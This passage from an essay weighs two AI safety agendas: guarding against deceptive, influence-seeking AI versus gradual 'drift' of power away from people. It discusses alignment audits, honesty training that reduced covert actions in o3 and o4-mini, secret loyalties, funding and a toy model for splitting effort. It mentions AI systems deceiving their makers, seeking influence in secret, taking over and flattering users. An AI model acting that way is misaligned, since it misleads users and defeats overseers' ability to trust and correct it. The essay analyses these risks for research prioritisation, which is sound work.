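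For now, the two agendas conflict less in practice than in theory. Davidson's case for delegation requires strong evidence of deep alignment, which current tests can't provide because auditors know their detection rate only for goals that researchers planted. Someone worried about deception and someone worried about drift would both keep people in charge of refusals and appeals today.

They would disagree once the evidence improved. The ministry could then delegate decisions that it can easily reverse, such as approving routine payments, and keep enough trained staff to take back the rest. Davidson would count the extra staff as waste, but their cost is modest compared with having an agency that can't change course. The argument is harder to make where human involvement leads to deaths. If aligned AI diagnosed patients much better than doctors, it would be difficult to defend requiring a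 doctor's judgement in every case.

### Honest to whom

Making AI honest is the strongest candidate for work that helps with both problems. An AI system that reports its own aims truthfully can't easily seek influence in secret. Davidson's argument also depends on leaders having truthful advisers, and claimants can't know what they are losing unless their representatives are truthful.

The training that reduced covert actions in o3 and o4-mini was meant to keep models honest with the people who develop and use them. Addressing drift also requires honesty towards others. An agent could report everything to the ministry and still present the ministry's case to claimants in the most favourable light. MacAskill wants AI advisers that don't flatter their users or merely serve their narrow self-interest, at least when the stakes are high, as in political advice. Users may not reward this behaviour,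 in which case a developer that relied on their ratings would train it away.

Audits can serve both agendas too, if auditors look for loyalties as well as hidden goals. 80,000 Hours points out that an alignment audit makes it harder for people or AI systems to tamper with a model's objectives. It also recommends training AI to follow the law, and testing the documents that set out how a model should behave, to make sure the model won't help with a power grab. Tighter security inside AI companies would make it harder to insert a secret loyalty. These measures would catch an official who made the agency's agents favour the governing party's voters, but they wouldn't stop a ministry that openly and legally replaced its staff.

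### Who works on what

Far more people work on alignment than on drift. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at probably around 1,000, and the number working on many other risks in the tens. The 80,000 Hours profile *Extreme power concentration* counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations working on power concentration that AI could cause, and fewer doing so full time. A LessWrong post with the same title names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main groups working on what happens after alignment is solved.

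Funding seems just as uneven, though the figures are incomplete. In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, although more private money was available. That year one technical safety organisation, FAR.AI, secured more than $30 million in commitments, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

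Larger funding totals cover many kinds of AI work, so they don't show how much goes to each agenda. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million to AI in 2025, or 86% of its total. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic Ventures plans to donate $100 million this year.

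These counts leave out people on both sides. Competition lawyers, trade unions and election officials work against concentrated power without thinking of it as AI safety. AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for oversight, because a model that breaks into other companies' systems is hard to sell. No company has a similar reason to help its customers keep their staff, so work on drift depends more on governments and donors.

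### Splitting the effort

A simple model shows how the best split depends on the risks. Let r₁ be the chance of disaster through influence-seeking AI and r₂ the chance through drift. Let t₁ and t₂ measure how much good work on each problem does, and n₁ and n₂ the number of people working on it. If each doubling of staff does the same amount of good, then:

total benefit = r₁ × t₁ × log(n₁) + r₂ × t₂ × log(n₂)

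best share for drift = (r₂ × t₂) / (r₁ × t₁ + r₂ × t₂)

The table divides 1,000 people. The probabilities are illustrations, not estimates.

| Risk from influence-seeking AI | Risk from drift | People on drift if the work is equally effective | People on drift if it is one-fifth as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 91 | 20 |
| 10% | 5% | 333 | 91 |
| 10% | 10% | 500 | 167 |
| 2% | 10% | 833 | 500 |

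The top row uses Davidson's factor of ten. Even then, a few dozen people is too few unless work on drift is much less effective. It may be, since one reason 80,000 Hours lists for not prioritising the problem is the view that it has no good solutions. But Davidson's factor applies only to everyone losing power despite solved alignment. If "drift" also includes a gradual shift to rule by a few, which he considers much more plausible, one of the lower rows fits his views better.

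Nobody has good numbers for the table. *New 80k problem profile*, about 80,000 Hours' profile of power concentration, lists the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse as something the profile's author wishes researchers understood better.

The model also treats the risks as separate, although preventing drift is worth little if influence-seeking AI takes over. Suppose someone puts the chance of such a takeover at 80%, and the chance of drift at 20% if takeover is avoided. The simple formula gives drift a fifth of the effort. Counting work on each risk as useful only when the other is avoided lowers that to about 6%. A person who is nearly certain that AI systems will deceive their makers therefore has good reason to work almost entirely on oversight.

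The formula also assumes that extra people always help. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity about power concentration could give ambitious people the idea of seeking power, or set off a scramble for it. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind for now rather than work on it directly, and suggests that those who do work on it favour measures that are hard to misuse, such as transparency and audits.

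Skills don't transfer easily between the two problems either. An expert in reading a model's activations may know nothing about administrative law, so moving 300 such experts to work on drift would produce mostly beginners. The table is therefore more useful to donors and people who haven't yet chosen a field than to people already working in one.
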